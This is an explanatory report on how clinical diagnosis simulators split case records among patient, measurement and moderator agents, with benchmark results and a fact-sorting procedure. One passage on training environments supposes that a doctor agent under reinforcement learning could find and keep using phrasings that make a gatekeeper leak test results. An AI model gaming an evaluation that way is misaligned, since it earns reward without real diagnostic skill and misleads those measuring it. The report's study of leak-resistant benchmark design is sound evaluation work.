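# Dividing case knowledge among patient, measurement and moderator agents in clinical simulators

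## What a clinical simulator is and why it withholds information

A clinical simulator is a test environment for AI models that diagnose patients. The model plays the doctor, and software plays a patient who describes symptoms, a laboratory that returns results, and an examiner who marks the final diagnosis. The model starts with a sentence or so about the patient and has to find out the rest by asking questions and ordering tests. Medical schools have long examined students in much the same way. In an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a student questions an actor who has learned a patient's part, and an examiner scores the encounter.

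### Written cases and interactive cases

Most tests of medical AI use written cases. MedQA, one of the best known, is a collection of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exams. A typical diagnostic question gives the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory values in one paragraph, followed by a short list of answers. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models' best score on the licensing questions rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, compared with a human pass mark of 60% and an expert score of 87%.

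A written case question skips a large part of a doctor's work, because its author has already decided which facts are worth mentioning. If the question mentions a long flight, a swollen calf and an abnormal blood test, the model only has to name the disease that fits. In an interactive case, the model gets each of these facts only if it asks for it, and it can ask the wrong questions, order the wrong test or stop too early.

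The table shows an invented case record, the full set of facts about one patient from which a simulator builds all its roles.

| Part of the record | Fact | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 58-year-old woman with two days of breathlessness and chest pain on breathing in | Fits several illnesses, pneumonia among them |
| History | A nine-hour flight a week ago | Long sitting raises the risk of a clot in the leg |
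| Noticed at home | A swollen calf | A possible sign of such a clot |
| Measured at home | 91% on her own oximeter, a fingertip clip that reads blood oxygen | Low; healthy people usually read 95% or more |
| Examination | Pulse of 112; a 3 cm difference between the calves | A fast heart rate, and swelling that a tape measure confirms |
| Blood test | D-dimer of 2,400 ng/mL | D-dimer is a fragment of dissolving clot; the usual cut-off is about 500 |
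| Scan | CT angiography shows a clot | The scan images the arteries of the lungs and settles the question |
| Treatment | Apixaban, started afterwards | A drug that stops clots from growing |
| Not done | Echocardiogram | An ultrasound of the heart |
| Diagnosis | Pulmonary embolism | A clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs |

A medical student would get this right as a written question, because the flight, calf, D-dimer and CT are all given together. The interactive version starts with only a breathless woman whose chest hurts. A model that first suspects pneumonia may ask about cough and fever, and order a chest X-ray but never the CT.

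### AgentClinic and its four roles

AgentClinic, posted as a preprint in 2024 and published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026, is a convenient base design because it is simple and other groups have reused it. It runs four agents, each with its own instructions and share of the case record.

The doctor agent is the AI model under test. Before asking its first question, it reads its instructions, minimal context about the patient and a brief objective, such as "Evaluate the patient presenting with chest pain, palpitations, and shortness of breath". The patient agent is a language model that holds the symptoms and medical history and answers questions about them, but it does not hold the diagnosis. The measurement agent holds physical examination findings and test results and returns them on request. The moderator holds the correct diagnosis and judges the doctor agent's answer against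 it.

All four agents draw on one structured file. Schmidgall and colleagues took a sample of diagnostic questions, had GPT-4 sort the facts of each into a template modelled on the OSCE, and then checked every case by hand. The field names, given in the appendices of the preprint *AgentClinic* (2024), correspond closely to the roles: an objective for the doctor; a "patient actor" block with demographics, history, symptoms, past illnesses and social history; a block of physical examination findings; a block of test results; and the correct diagnosis. The role split is the rule that determines which roles may hold each fact, and AgentClinic applies it by assigning whole blocks. Some other simulators have no role split and give the entire record to a single model, a gatekeeper, which answers every question and test request.

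The benchmark's main set, AgentClinic-MedQA, has 215 cases built from medical licensing exam questions. A second set comes from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records, and a third uses 120 image-based case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

### From first question to verdict

Suppose the invented patient were an AgentClinic case. The doctor agent is instructed to assess a woman with breathlessness and chest pain. It asks when the trouble started, and the patient agent says two days ago. It asks about recent travel, and the patient agent mentions the flight. If the doctor agent hadn't asked, the patient agent probably wouldn't have mentioned it.

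The prompt in *AgentClinic* instructs the doctor agent to order a test by writing "REQUEST TEST" followed by the test's name, and to write "DIAGNOSIS READY" followed by the disease once it has decided. A controller, the program that passes each message to the right role and logs it, can look for these phrases. A request for a D-dimer goes to the measurement agent, which returns 2,400 ng/mL. A request for CT angiography returns a result showing the clot. The doctor agent then declares pulmonary embolism, and the dialogue ends.

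The moderator receives the correct diagnosis and the doctor agent's closing message, judges whether they name the same disease, and answers only yes or no. The moderator is a language model because the closing message is free text. A doctor agent might write "PE" for pulmonary embolism, or include the diagnosis in a long sentence about the blood results, and a program that compared strings would mark both wrong.

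Most experiments allow 20 turns. A turn is one message from the doctor agent and one reply from the patient agent, the measurement agent or a tool. Test orders and questions count toward the same limit, so each test ordered leaves the doctor agent one fewer question. After the last turn, it must commit to a diagnosis.

The turn limit has a large effect on the score. With GPT-4 as the doctor agent, Schmidgall and colleagues measured 52% accuracy at 20 turns, 38% at 15 and 25% at 10, partly because the doctor agent never gave a diagnosis in some runs. Accuracy also fell when they allowed more than 20 turns, to 48% at 25 and 43% at 30, which they attributed to the longer text the model had to handle. AgentClinic scores measured at different turn limits are therefore weak evidence of which model is the better diagnostician.

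It is less certain how realistically the agents play their roles. Three clinicians rated 20 dialogues for realism on a ten-point scale and gave the patient agent 6.7, the measurement agent 6.3 and the doctor agent 6.2. These scores are middling, the sample is small, and all three raters co-wrote the paper.

### The scores

The headline results are out of date because the general-purpose models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 journal version reports the same figures for these models, alongside results for several medical models and three physicians who worked under the same instructions and limits.

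| Doctor agent | Accuracy on MedQA cases | Accuracy on MIMIC-IV cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical model) | 58.3% | 38.1% |
| Three physicians | 54% | no figure |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5% | 13.5% |

The top scores on the MedQA cases have a margin of about 3.3 points, which matches one standard error for 215 cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4 is therefore probably real, but its lead over OpenBioLLM may well be noise. The physicians' score of 54% comes from only three people and has a margin of 28.5 points, so it cannot show whether any model is better or worse than doctors.

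A model's score on the original multiple-choice questions only weakly predicted its score on the same material in interactive form. Some models fell to less than a tenth of their multiple-choice accuracy. The *AgentClinic* (2026) project page concludes that static question sets "dramatically overestimate clinical competence". That may be right, but the interactive version not only withholds findings but also removes the answer options and requires the model to keep to a dialogue format within a fixed number of turns. A weak model could fail on the format alone. Llama 3 nearly doubled its accuracy, to 41.1%, when it could keep a notebook from case to case, which suggests that its poor result was not due only to missing medical knowledge.

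The NEJM cases come closer to isolating the effect of withholding information. In one condition the doctor agent received the medical image at the start, and in the other it had to request it. Accuracy was only about two percentage points lower for each of the four models when the agent had to request the image, falling from 37.2% to 35.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 27.7% to 25.4% for GPT-4, from 21.4% to 19.1% for GPT-4o and from 8.0% to 6.1% for GPT-4o-mini. These cases revolve around an image, so a doctor agent has a fair idea of what to ask for. The invented patient is harder in this respect because nothing in her complaint points to a particular scan.

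Schmidgall and colleagues also measured how much of the available information the doctor agent collected. They manually reviewed GPT-4's dialogues for a sample of cases and counted how many of the relevant facts in the original question had come out. The average was 67%, with 72% in cases that GPT-4 diagnosed correctly and 63% in cases it got wrong. This difference is consistent with the idea that asking well matters, but it is modest and does not establish cause, because an easy case might have both facts that are easier to elicit and a simpler diagnosis.

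Newer results are harder to interpret as a simple accuracy on these cases. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) tested agent systems, which add planning steps and tools to a language model, and reported 29.2% on the NEJM cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher without these additions in the original experiments, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. The later study ran the patient, measurement and moderator roles on GPT-4o-mini, and changing the patient model alone can move scores by several points.

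Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 107 AgentClinic cases on a dozen models, most of them from 2025, as part of *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. They summarize the results as a win rate, which is how often a model outscores the others, dataset by dataset. GPT-5.2 came first on the open-ended tasks, which include AgentClinic, with a win rate of 0.639, and GPT-5.1 came second with 0.624. These figures pool AgentClinic with medical conversations, note-writing and other work, so they don't show what share of simulated patients GPT-5.2 diagnosed correctly. Each dataset is also weighted by the logarithm of its size, so the 107 AgentClinic cases count for a little over half as much as the 5,000 conversations of HealthBench, which is in the same group. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the suite's multiple-choice and other automatically checkable tasks but came eighth of twelve on the open-ended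 ones, which resembles the older finding about MedQA.

### Why it matters which role reveals a fact

All of these scores rest on the assumption that the doctor agent got each finding by asking the right role for it. That assumption can fail if the patient agent in the invented case holds the whole case record. When the doctor agent asks how she has been feeling, she might reply that she has been short of breath for two days and that the CT showed a clot in her lung. The doctor agent then names pulmonary embolism on its second turn, and the moderator answers yes. This run counts as much as one in which the doctor agent asked about the flight, ordered a D-dimer, and then ordered the scan.

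This is a leak: a case fact that reaches the doctor agent from a role, or at a time, that could not have supplied it in a clinic. Its effect on the score is easy to work out in a simplified setting. Let *p* be the share of runs in which a doctor agent orders the CT of its own accord. Let *h* be its accuracy when it has the CT result and *l* its accuracy when it does not. Without a leak its score is

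*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *l*.

If the patient agent always reveals the CT result, every run includes it, and the score is *h*. This leak raises the score by (1 − *p*) × (*h* − *l*).

In a hypothetical example, two doctor agents are each right 95% of the time with a scan and 50% of the time without it. The first orders the scan in 90% of runs and the second in 40%, so in a sound simulator they score 90.5% and 68%. If the scan result leaks in every run, both score 95%. The first agent gains 4.5 points and the second gains 27, so the leak favours the agent that orders too few tests and removes the difference the simulator was meant to measure. The leak can't be detected from final accuracy, because the moderator compares only two diagnoses, but it can be found in the transcript.

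A simulator can also withhold too much. If it lists the swollen calf only under examination findings, the patient agent cannot mention it when the doctor agent asks about her legs, although a real patient would do so at once. The doctor agent then loses credit for a sensible question. The patient agent can also report some measurements without leaking information. She has read 91% off her own oximeter, so she can report that figure at any point in the conversation, but she cannot report the results of a CT scan that nobody has ordered yet.

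## Choosing between one gatekeeper and several roles

The leak in the invented pulmonary embolism case was possible because the patient agent had the CT result. A designer can give the whole case record to a gatekeeper with instructions about what to disclose, or give the CT result to another role so that the patient agent never sees it. Designers make this choice early because it affects how much preparation each case needs, how many models run in each conversation and which leaks remain possible. Four simulators that appeared between 2024 and 2026 made this choice differently.

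### How four simulators divide the record

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) has a single gatekeeper. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built the benchmark from 304 clinicopathological conferences, which are published discussions of difficult cases, from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor agent reads an abstract of two or three sentences, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. The gatekeeper, the language model o4-mini, has access to the full case file, including the final diagnosis, and answers every request. Physicians devised its rules, which tell it to give results only for tests ordered explicitly, to turn down vague requests and never to interpret findings. A separate model judges the doctor agent's diagnosis, and another component adds up the cost of the tests.

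In *AI Hospital*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) divided the information in each of 506 Chinese medical records among three language models. The Patient holds what they call subjective information, such as symptoms, past illnesses and habits. The Examiner, which is the measurement agent, holds test reports. The Chief Physician holds everything, including the diagnosis and treatment, and scores the doctor agent's report after the consultation. Unusually, test orders go through the Patient. When the doctor agent recommends a CT, the Patient passes the request to the Examiner, which extracts the name of the test and then finds the matching report. The Patient's prompt also includes an instruction to repeat the result to the doctor agent.

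In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested a doctor agent called MIRA on 574 MIMIC-IV cases covering eight diagnoses, including 90 cases of pulmonary embolism. The patient agent is a language model that answers from a summary of the clinical history and a list of home medications. For examination findings and test results, MIRA sends a structured request to a record server, which returns what the real hospital recorded. The server gives only the earliest value for each test, so that the patient appears as she did on arrival, before any treatment. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* later adapted this pairing of doctor and patient agents. It left out the hospital data standard that MIRA uses and added cases from another benchmark, so the arrangement doesn't depend on one hospital's records or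 format.

*ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four, is built on 150,000 cases from electronic health records. It has six roles, two of them patients. The observable patient talks to the doctor agent and holds only what a patient could report. The latent patient holds the complete record, including the diagnosis, and never exchanges messages with the doctor agent. It supplies information to the measurement agent, a "laboratory physician" that handles examinations, blood tests and scans. The other three roles are the doctor agent, the controller and a judge that scores the run by fixed rules.

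| Simulator | Symptoms and history | Examination findings | Test results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBench | Gatekeeper (language model) | Gatekeeper (language model) | Gatekeeper (language model) | Gatekeeper and judge (language models) |
| AI Hospital | Patient (language model) | Chief Physician; no answering role named | Examiner (language model) | Chief Physician (language model) |
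| MIRA | Patient agent (language model) | Record server (lookup) | Record server (lookup) | Evaluator (language model) |
| ClinVerse | Observable patient (language model) | Laboratory physician (lookup in the latent patient's record) | Laboratory physician (lookup if recorded, otherwise a trained predictor) | Latent patient (stored record) and judge (fixed rules) |

AI Hospital's row has a gap because its three categories of information include blood counts, urine tests and X-rays but not the physical examination. However, a sample record in the paper has a separate block for the examination.

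The number of roles that hold case facts and answer the doctor agent's requests shows how far a design divides the record better than the total number of roles does. ClinVerse's six roles, for example, include the doctor agent itself, a controller that only passes messages and a judge that stays out of the consultation. SDBench has one role that holds case facts and answers requests, and the other three simulators have two. Those three divide the record in roughly the same place, with one role covering what the patient can tell and the other covering what someone has to measure.

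### What one gatekeeper does well

A gatekeeper can keep its answers consistent because it sees the whole case. Suppose the doctor agent asks the invented patient whether her calf hurts when she walks, and her record mentions swelling but does not mention pain. A gatekeeper can see the clot and the 3 cm difference between the calves, and can give an answer that fits them. A patient agent that holds only her history can't see either. MIRA's patient agent would say no, because its instructions are to treat any symptom missing from its summary as absent. If the examination findings also listed a tender calf, the two roles would appear to contradict each other, and the doctor agent could not tell that the simulator had caused the conflict.

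In pilot studies with physicians and language models, Nori and colleagues found that a significant fraction of requests were for details missing from the published case. Their gatekeeper answers these requests by writing a plausible finding, which it can fit to the case because it has all the other details. A role that had only blood results would have much less information to work from.

A single gatekeeper is also simpler to prepare, because it can work from a case report much as the journal printed it, while dividing the case among several roles requires sorting every fact. AgentClinic's developers used GPT-4 to sort the facts and then checked each case by hand. Chen and colleagues automated the work for ClinVerse, but their pipeline still has to remove text that reveals the diagnosis, break the history into separate facts and store the examination findings elsewhere.

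Whether a single gatekeeper takes less computation than several roles depends on the system it replaces. A gatekeeper needs one model reply per request, while a test order in AI Hospital can take four: the Patient forwards the order, the Examiner extracts the test name, the Examiner writes the result, and the Patient repeats it. MIRA's record server returns blood results without a language model, so splitting the roles takes less computation in that comparison. A gatekeeper also has to process the full case file for every answer, even when the question is only about a cough.

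### The weakness of relying on instructions

A gatekeeper's instructions are the only safeguard against it disclosing a fact early. Deleting the diagnosis from its file would help little, because the CT report in the invented case describes a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The gatekeeper has to hold that report to return it when the doctor agent orders the scan.

Instructions can work well in ordinary use. When a panel of physicians reviewed 508 replies from SDBench's gatekeeper, they flagged eight as potentially problematic and judged that none had leaked the diagnosis. But a case contains many replies. If problems occurred independently at that rate, a case with 20 replies would have about a 27% chance of containing at least one. The review also covered only one model with one set of rules, so a designer who changes either has to repeat it.

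A gatekeeper's leaks are also harder to spot in a log. If a CT result appears in a patient agent's message before anyone has ordered a CT, the message is suspect because of where it came from. In SDBench, every fact comes from the same source, so a reviewer has to compare each reply with the request that prompted it. Nori and colleagues' basic prompt makes this easier by telling the doctor agent to label each request as a question or a test and not to mix the two in one turn.

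### What a split makes impossible

The advantage of a split can be put exactly. Let *K* be the part of the record that a role holds, *D* the dialogue it has seen so far, *H* the rest of the record and *A* its next reply. If *H* never enters the role's input, then

P(*A* | *K*, *D*, *H*) = P(*A* | *K*, *D*).

The equation means that once *K* and *D* are fixed, changing the hidden facts does not change the probability of any reply. A patient agent without the CT report is exactly as likely to mention a clot when the scan was clear as when it showed one. It can guess or invent a result, but it cannot disclose the real one, however the doctor agent words its question. For a gatekeeper, *K* is the whole record and *H* is empty, so the equation does not rule out disclosure.

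The guarantee holds only if *K* contains no hidden facts. MIRA's patient agent shows how one can get in. Its history summary comes from the notes of a real hospital stay and, according to the instructions printed in Ferber and colleagues' supplement, may include events from after the simulated moment, such as procedures in the emergency department. The agent must ignore these events and never reveal them. It therefore acts as a gatekeeper for these facts, and again only an instruction prevents it from revealing them. Removing them from the summary before the run would restore the guarantee.

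The dialogue *D* can also carry facts between roles. After the first test in AI Hospital, the Patient has seen the result because it has to repeat it. The doctor agent ordered the test, so this isn't a leak, but it does put a language model between the doctor agent and the report. The same prompt tells the Patient to speak colloquially, keep its answers as short as possible and give only the most important information. A D-dimer of 2,400 ng/mL could easily become "one of my blood tests was high". In Fan and colleagues' description of the dialogue, the Examiner also reports back to the doctor agent, which would limit the loss of detail. A controller that sent the Examiner's report straight to the doctor agent would avoid the problem.

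Splitting the roles also doesn't stop a role from inventing things. Before adding a self-check, Chen and colleagues put deliberately probing questions to ClinVerse's patient, and their screening found test-related disclosures in 87% of replies with a single patient model and 66% with the divided one. The divided patient holds no unrevealed test results, so the screening probably matched words and could not reliably tell real results from fabricated ones. A fabricated CT result doesn't give away the answer as a real one does, but it can still mislead the doctor agent.

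### The price of separation

Keeping the diagnosis from a role also makes it harder for that role to stay consistent with the diagnosis. The hospital records in ClinVerse often lack a patient's social background, so Chen and colleagues add a profile from Synthea, a program that generates artificial patient histories. The profile can include earlier illnesses, long-term medications and allergies. It takes account of the patient's age, sex and secondary diagnoses, but leaves out the main diagnosis so that the added history cannot hint at it. The generator therefore cannot check the profile against the main diagnosis. If that diagnosis is a new clot, the generator could add a long-standing prescription for an anticoagulant, which would make a clot less likely and might lead a doctor agent away from the right answer. Chen and colleagues remove inconsistent profiles afterwards, in a step that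 needs access to more of the case than the generator had.

The latent patient addresses part of this problem by keeping one complete version of the case inside the simulator, where the doctor agent can't question it. When the record has no result for a test, the predictor can use the rest of the case, much as SDBench's gatekeeper does. The observable patient can't do this when it writes an answer, but its self-check compares each draft with both the underlying case evidence and what the patient may know, and can reject a statement that the case does not support. ClinVerse thus recovers some of a gatekeeper's consistency, but it has more components to build and test.

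With several roles, each request must also reach the right one, a problem that a single gatekeeper avoids. "Is her calf warm?" could be a question for the patient or a request for an examination, and the wrong role may have no answer. MIRA leaves the choice to the doctor agent, which either writes to the patient or calls a tool. In ClinVerse the doctor agent also chooses the type of action, and the controller validates the action before passing it on. AI Hospital relies on the Patient to recognise a test order and forward it, so a weak patient model can fail to pass on a valid request.

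### Which design suits which purpose

One gatekeeper is a reasonable choice for an exam-style benchmark built from published cases, because the cases are long, their facts depend on one another, and doctor agents will ask for details missing from the published case. With only a few hundred cases, physicians can also review a useful sample of the replies. SDBench used one gatekeeper and produced a wide spread of scores, with o3 at 78.6% and GPT-4o at 49.3%. The design is better suited to testing how doctor agents choose tests than how they talk to patients, because the gatekeeper answers questions about history in clinical language. It would say "pleuritic chest pain", where a patient would say that it hurts to breathe in.

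A training environment needs the stronger barrier. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so if some odd phrasing gets a gatekeeper to disclose a result, a doctor agent that practises on thousands of cases has a good chance of finding it and continuing to use it. Chen and colleagues do not report an agent that learned such a trick, but they show how much rewards can change the way an agent gathers information. They gave a fine-tuned version of the small model Qwen3-8B 30 steps of reinforcement learning. Compared with the original model, it collected less of the patient's undisclosed information (6.7%, down from 14.3%) but covered more of the recorded tests (45.2%, up from 40.7%). Its accuracy on the more specific of two diagnosis scores rose from 7.8% to 16.6%. The trained agent thus relied less on the patient and more on the laboratory. If the simulated patient had leaked test results,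 the same process could have taught the agent to rely on the patient instead.

A split also makes the reward easier to calculate. ClinVerse scores questions to the patient separately from test orders, which is straightforward when the two kinds of fact are stored in different places and the controller logs each one as it is revealed. Lookup also helps with scale, since some of the training methods that Chen and colleagues tried used 5,000 recorded consultations.

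Chen and colleagues also tested whether training carries over from one simulator to the other. Most methods trained in ClinVerse improved diagnosis in AI Hospital, in the best case raising the F1 score for naming the right diseases from 23.3 to 31.7 out of 100. Of three methods trained in AI Hospital and tested in ClinVerse, two made the doctor agent worse and one helped slightly. Chen and colleagues read these results as support for ClinVerse's design, but they are weak evidence about role splits because both simulators divide the record. The simulators also differ in their case sources, and ClinVerse supplied far more training cases.

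MIRA's combination of a conversational patient and a record lookup is arguably the best design for comparing a model with human doctors. Physicians in that study saw the patient's chief complaint, typed questions into a chat window and ordered tests through checkboxes and text fields, which is close to how they work in a hospital. They had the same range of actions as MIRA, and the same order for the same patient returned the same recorded value, whoever placed it. SDBench, where physicians reached 20% accuracy, also gave physicians and models the same opening text and the same gatekeeper. But its gatekeeper writes a new reply to each request, so a physician who types four words and a model that writes a detailed request may get different amounts of information about the same finding. A designer who uses a gatekeeper for this comparison should check whether longer requests get fuller answers.

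Participants with equal access to information may not put equal effort into collecting it. In the MIRA study, the home medication list was available only through the patient agent, and MIRA documented 95.2% of the drugs on it. Board-certified physicians documented 12.5%, and a group of mixed seniority documented 18.1%, even though the scoring gave them full credit for notes such as "continue home medications". Ferber and colleagues attribute this mainly to emergency department habits, since doctors there treat the urgent problem first and often leave the full list for later. Scoring history-taking by the number of facts collected would have counted that habit as a lack of skill.

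## Assigning each finding in the record to a role

A designer who chooses several roles must decide which of them may hold each fact in the case record. AgentClinic assigns whole blocks of the record to roles, which works for most facts, but not for the swollen calf in the invented pulmonary embolism case, which the patient has noticed and an examiner has measured. Real hospital records are harder to divide, because doctors write much of them after they know the diagnosis and have no reason to note who knew what at the time. Sorting the record one fact at a time is safer.

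### The procedure

1. Break the record into single facts. A fact is small enough when one person could have learned all of it at one moment.
2. Give each fact an identifier and a time, and keep the words of the record it came from.
3. Ask who could have known the fact when the consultation began, or could find it out during the consultation by examining or testing the patient.
4. Assign the fact to the role that plays that person, or delete it if nobody could have known it.

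Suppose the record contains the sentence "CT angiography showed a clot and we started apixaban". The measurement agent needs the test result, but no role should mention the treatment, which came later, so the sentence has to be split into two facts.

Simulators differ in how finely they divide the findings in a record. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built VivaBench, a benchmark of 990 published case reports modelled on medical students' oral exams. One examiner module answers every request, but it searches a different part of the record for history, physical examination, imaging and laboratory requests, so the designers had to sort findings in much the same way. VivaBench stores each symptom as one object with fields such as onset, location and severity, while ClinVerse, by Chen and colleagues,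 breaks the history into small separate units. Both approaches suit a role split as long as no field mixes facts that belong to different roles. Smaller units make scoring more exact, since the controller can log that the doctor agent learned of a pain but never asked when it began.

Chiu and colleagues also keep the excerpt behind each field, so that a reviewer can trace it to the source. This is worth copying because a language model did the first conversion and clinicians sometimes filled in what a report only implied. A designer should label such additions so that readers can later tell recorded findings from added ones.

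The time is easy to leave out. Chen and colleagues list a category, an importance label and an identifier for each unit, but no time. The role split depends on when somebody learned the fact, which can be later than when it became true. The clot was in the invented patient's lung before she saw a doctor, but nobody knew about it until the scan.

Times also matter for tests that a hospital repeated. VivaBench merges repeat admissions for the same complaint into one encounter, and an example from Chiu and colleagues puts three values for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, into a single field. The values come from one, three and five hours, so a doctor agent that orders the test at the first hour would also get the two later results. MIRA avoids this by returning only the earliest value, but that hides a rise that a doctor would see by repeating the test. If the three values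 were stored as separate facts with their times, the measurement agent could return the first value on the first order and the next on a repeat.

### The same division in symbols

Chen and colleagues write a case as

*C* = (*U*, *E*, *y*).

*U* is the set of facts that the doctor agent can learn by asking the patient, and *u* is a single fact in that set. *E* is the set of examination items, which includes vital signs, laboratory tests and scans. The diagnosis *y* is a code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, such as I26 for pulmonary embolism. In this report's terms, the patient agent receives *U*, the measurement agent receives *E* and the moderator agent receives *y*.

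A part of *U*, written *U*₀, appears in the opening text. The doctor agent has to ask for the rest:

*U*_ask = *U* \ *U*₀,

where the backslash means "without". Each fact *u* has a weight *w*(*u*) of 3 if it is key evidence, 2 if it is supporting evidence and 1 if it is background. The score for history-taking is

*R*_info = (total weight of the facts in *U*_ask that the patient revealed) ÷ (total weight of all the facts in *U*_ask).

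The weights stop a doctor agent from scoring high by collecting many trivial details. If the opening text already contains everything in *U*, the score is 1 by convention.

Where a fact is assigned therefore affects the score as well as the conversation. ClinVerse's test coverage score counts laboratory, microbiology and radiology results but not physical examination findings. A swollen calf could earn the doctor agent three points if it is assigned to *U*, but would earn nothing in either score if it is assigned to *E*.

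The definitions leave some doubt about where physical signs belong. Chen and colleagues give "physical sign" as an example of the information in *U*, but when they build the cases they store physical examination findings in *E*. These are consistent if *U* holds the signs a patient can notice and *E* holds what an examiner finds. A designer who borrows the notation should make that distinction explicit.

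### What a patient can know

The third step needs a rule about what patients know, and the MIRA study includes a detailed one. Ferber and colleagues had a language model check the patient agent's answers against the documented history, and they told it which parts of that history a patient could be expected to know.

The judge had to assume that patients know their long-standing diagnoses, such as diabetes or an earlier heart attack, unless the record suggests otherwise. Patients also know what they feel and experience, including pain, dizziness, falls they remember and limits on what they can do. They need not know what only a clinician observed, such as appearing drowsy or having an abnormal gait on examination. They also need not know laboratory and scan findings, unless they have been told and the finding is now part of their medical history, or the information dates from before the conversation,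 even from earlier the same morning.

The instructions also cover how to interpret questions. "Do you have any chest pain?" refers to the present illness, while "Have you ever had chest pain?" covers the patient's whole life. "Do you take any medication?" usually refers to regular medicines, so a patient who took one ibuprofen for today's headache can truthfully say no. A patient agent can make these distinctions only if each fact has a time and each medicine is marked as regular or occasional.

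These rules are for grading answers and need some tightening before they can be used to sort facts. They allow a patient agent not to know her CT result, but they also allow her to report it, since correctly announcing the clot would be consistent with the record. To divide facts among roles, the rules have to bar the patient agent from holding the facts she currently need not know. The exception for earlier information is also broad, since a patient may have had blood taken in the morning without hearing the result. A stricter version would give her the result only if the record shows, or strongly implies, that someone told her.

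### Why the history of present illness needs sorting too

Hospital notes usually contain a section called the history of present illness, in which a doctor describes how the illness developed. It looks like a ready-made script for the patient agent, and Ferber and colleagues write in the main MIRA article that their patient agent's responses "strictly mirror" it. But this section is a doctor's summary of the case and often goes beyond what the patient said. For the invented patient it might read:

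> 58F with two days of dyspnoea and pleuritic chest pain, one week after a nine-hour flight. Noticed a swollen calf. SpO2 91% on home oximeter. In the ED, HR 112, calf circumference 3 cm greater than on the other side. D-dimer 2,400. CTA positive for PE. Started apixaban.

The patient could report everything up to the oximeter reading. The rest comes from the emergency department (ED), where staff measured her heart rate (HR) and ordered the CT angiography (CTA). A script that deleted everything after "In the ED" would work for this note, but it would leave in a diagnosis that appeared in the first line of another note.

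Ferber and colleagues knew of the problem and relied on instructing the patient agent to ignore later events. In a manual audit of 933 conversations, they found none in which the patient agent disclosed the diagnosis early. The instruction seems to have worked well for diagnoses, at least in ordinary conversations. The audit's only other category was earlier work-up that the patient already knew about, so a patient agent's disclosure of her pulse from the emergency department would have fit neither category.

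Copying the section whole can also give the patient agent too little information. Doctors often record earlier illnesses, family history and home medicines under other headings. MIRA's patient agent treats anything missing as absent, so it would deny having had an earlier clot if the clot appeared only under "past medical history" and was left out of the summary.

Sorting the findings does not make the patient's account fully realistic. In the reviews published with the MIRA article, one referee objected that a patient agent tied to the documented history turns the task into extracting information, whereas clinicians have to explore under uncertainty. The referee recommended trained patient actors as a harder test. The objection also applies to a sorted history, because a doctor has already turned the patient's story into a short list of relevant facts, and sorting only determines which agent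 may reveal them. The doctor may also have chosen those facts with hindsight, a problem that is most serious in the opening text.

### Signs, home readings and vital signs

Two roles may need to express the same finding differently. The invented patient hasn't measured her calves, so she can say only that one looks swollen, while the examiner can report a difference of 3 cm. The record should hold these as two linked facts, one for the patient agent and one for the measurement agent. If the designer gave both roles the sentence "3 cm difference between the calves", the patient would answer a question about her legs with an examination finding that nobody had asked for.

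The patient agent should get her own version of an examination sign only if the record shows that she noticed it. In a sample ClinVerse consultation, the patient said there was no limb weakness, but the record described subtle weakness on the right side and the examination found slow, clumsy movements of the right hand. The conversation is believable because people can overlook mild weakness. A designer who turned every examination finding into a complaint would have removed this discrepancy, and with it a reason for the doctor agent to examine the patient.

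Readings that a patient takes at home belong to the patient agent, along with their time and source. In the same ClinVerse consultation, the patient reported a blood pressure that sometimes reached 190–210, and the examination returned 115/74. Both can be correct because they were taken at different times. Without recorded times, a program or reviewer checking for contradictions might delete one, even though the swings in pressure were part of the patient's complaint.

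Staff measure vital signs such as pulse, temperature and blood pressure during the visit, and both Chen and colleagues and Chiu and colleagues group them with examination findings, so they fit most naturally with the measurement agent. In emergency department cases, where a nurse often takes these measurements before the doctor arrives, the opening text could reasonably include them instead. The choice should be the same for every case in a benchmark. Otherwise some doctor agents would have to use a turn to request a pulse that others were given at the start. The patient agent may say that her heart is racing if the record mentions it, but a pulse of 112 alone does not show that she felt it.

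### Earlier diagnoses and results

Long-standing diagnoses go to the patient agent, but the designer must check when each one was made. A discharge summary's list of past illnesses may include a kidney disease that doctors discovered during that hospital stay. The patient could not have reported it on arrival, and if blood tests revealed it, those results belong to the measurement agent.

A filter that hides the diagnosis should keep mentions of earlier episodes of the same disease. ClinVerse's pipeline removes text that reveals the diagnosis, and a designer might build such a filter by searching for the disease's name. In a case of pulmonary embolism, that filter would also delete "pulmonary embolism in 2019". A previous clot makes another one more likely, and a patient would normally mention it when asked about past illnesses, so the filter should check the date as well as the name.

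Results from an earlier visit or another hospital can often legitimately reach the doctor in two ways. A patient might say that a scan last week showed something on her pancreas, and the hospital might have the scan report. For their pancreatic cancer cases, Ferber and colleagues extracted scans and biopsies from before the admission into separate fields, with instructions to leave out anything from the current stay, and gave MIRA a tool for looking up the earlier documents. A simulator without such a tool could give the report to the measurement agent and, if someone had told the patient the result, a plain-language version to the patient agent.

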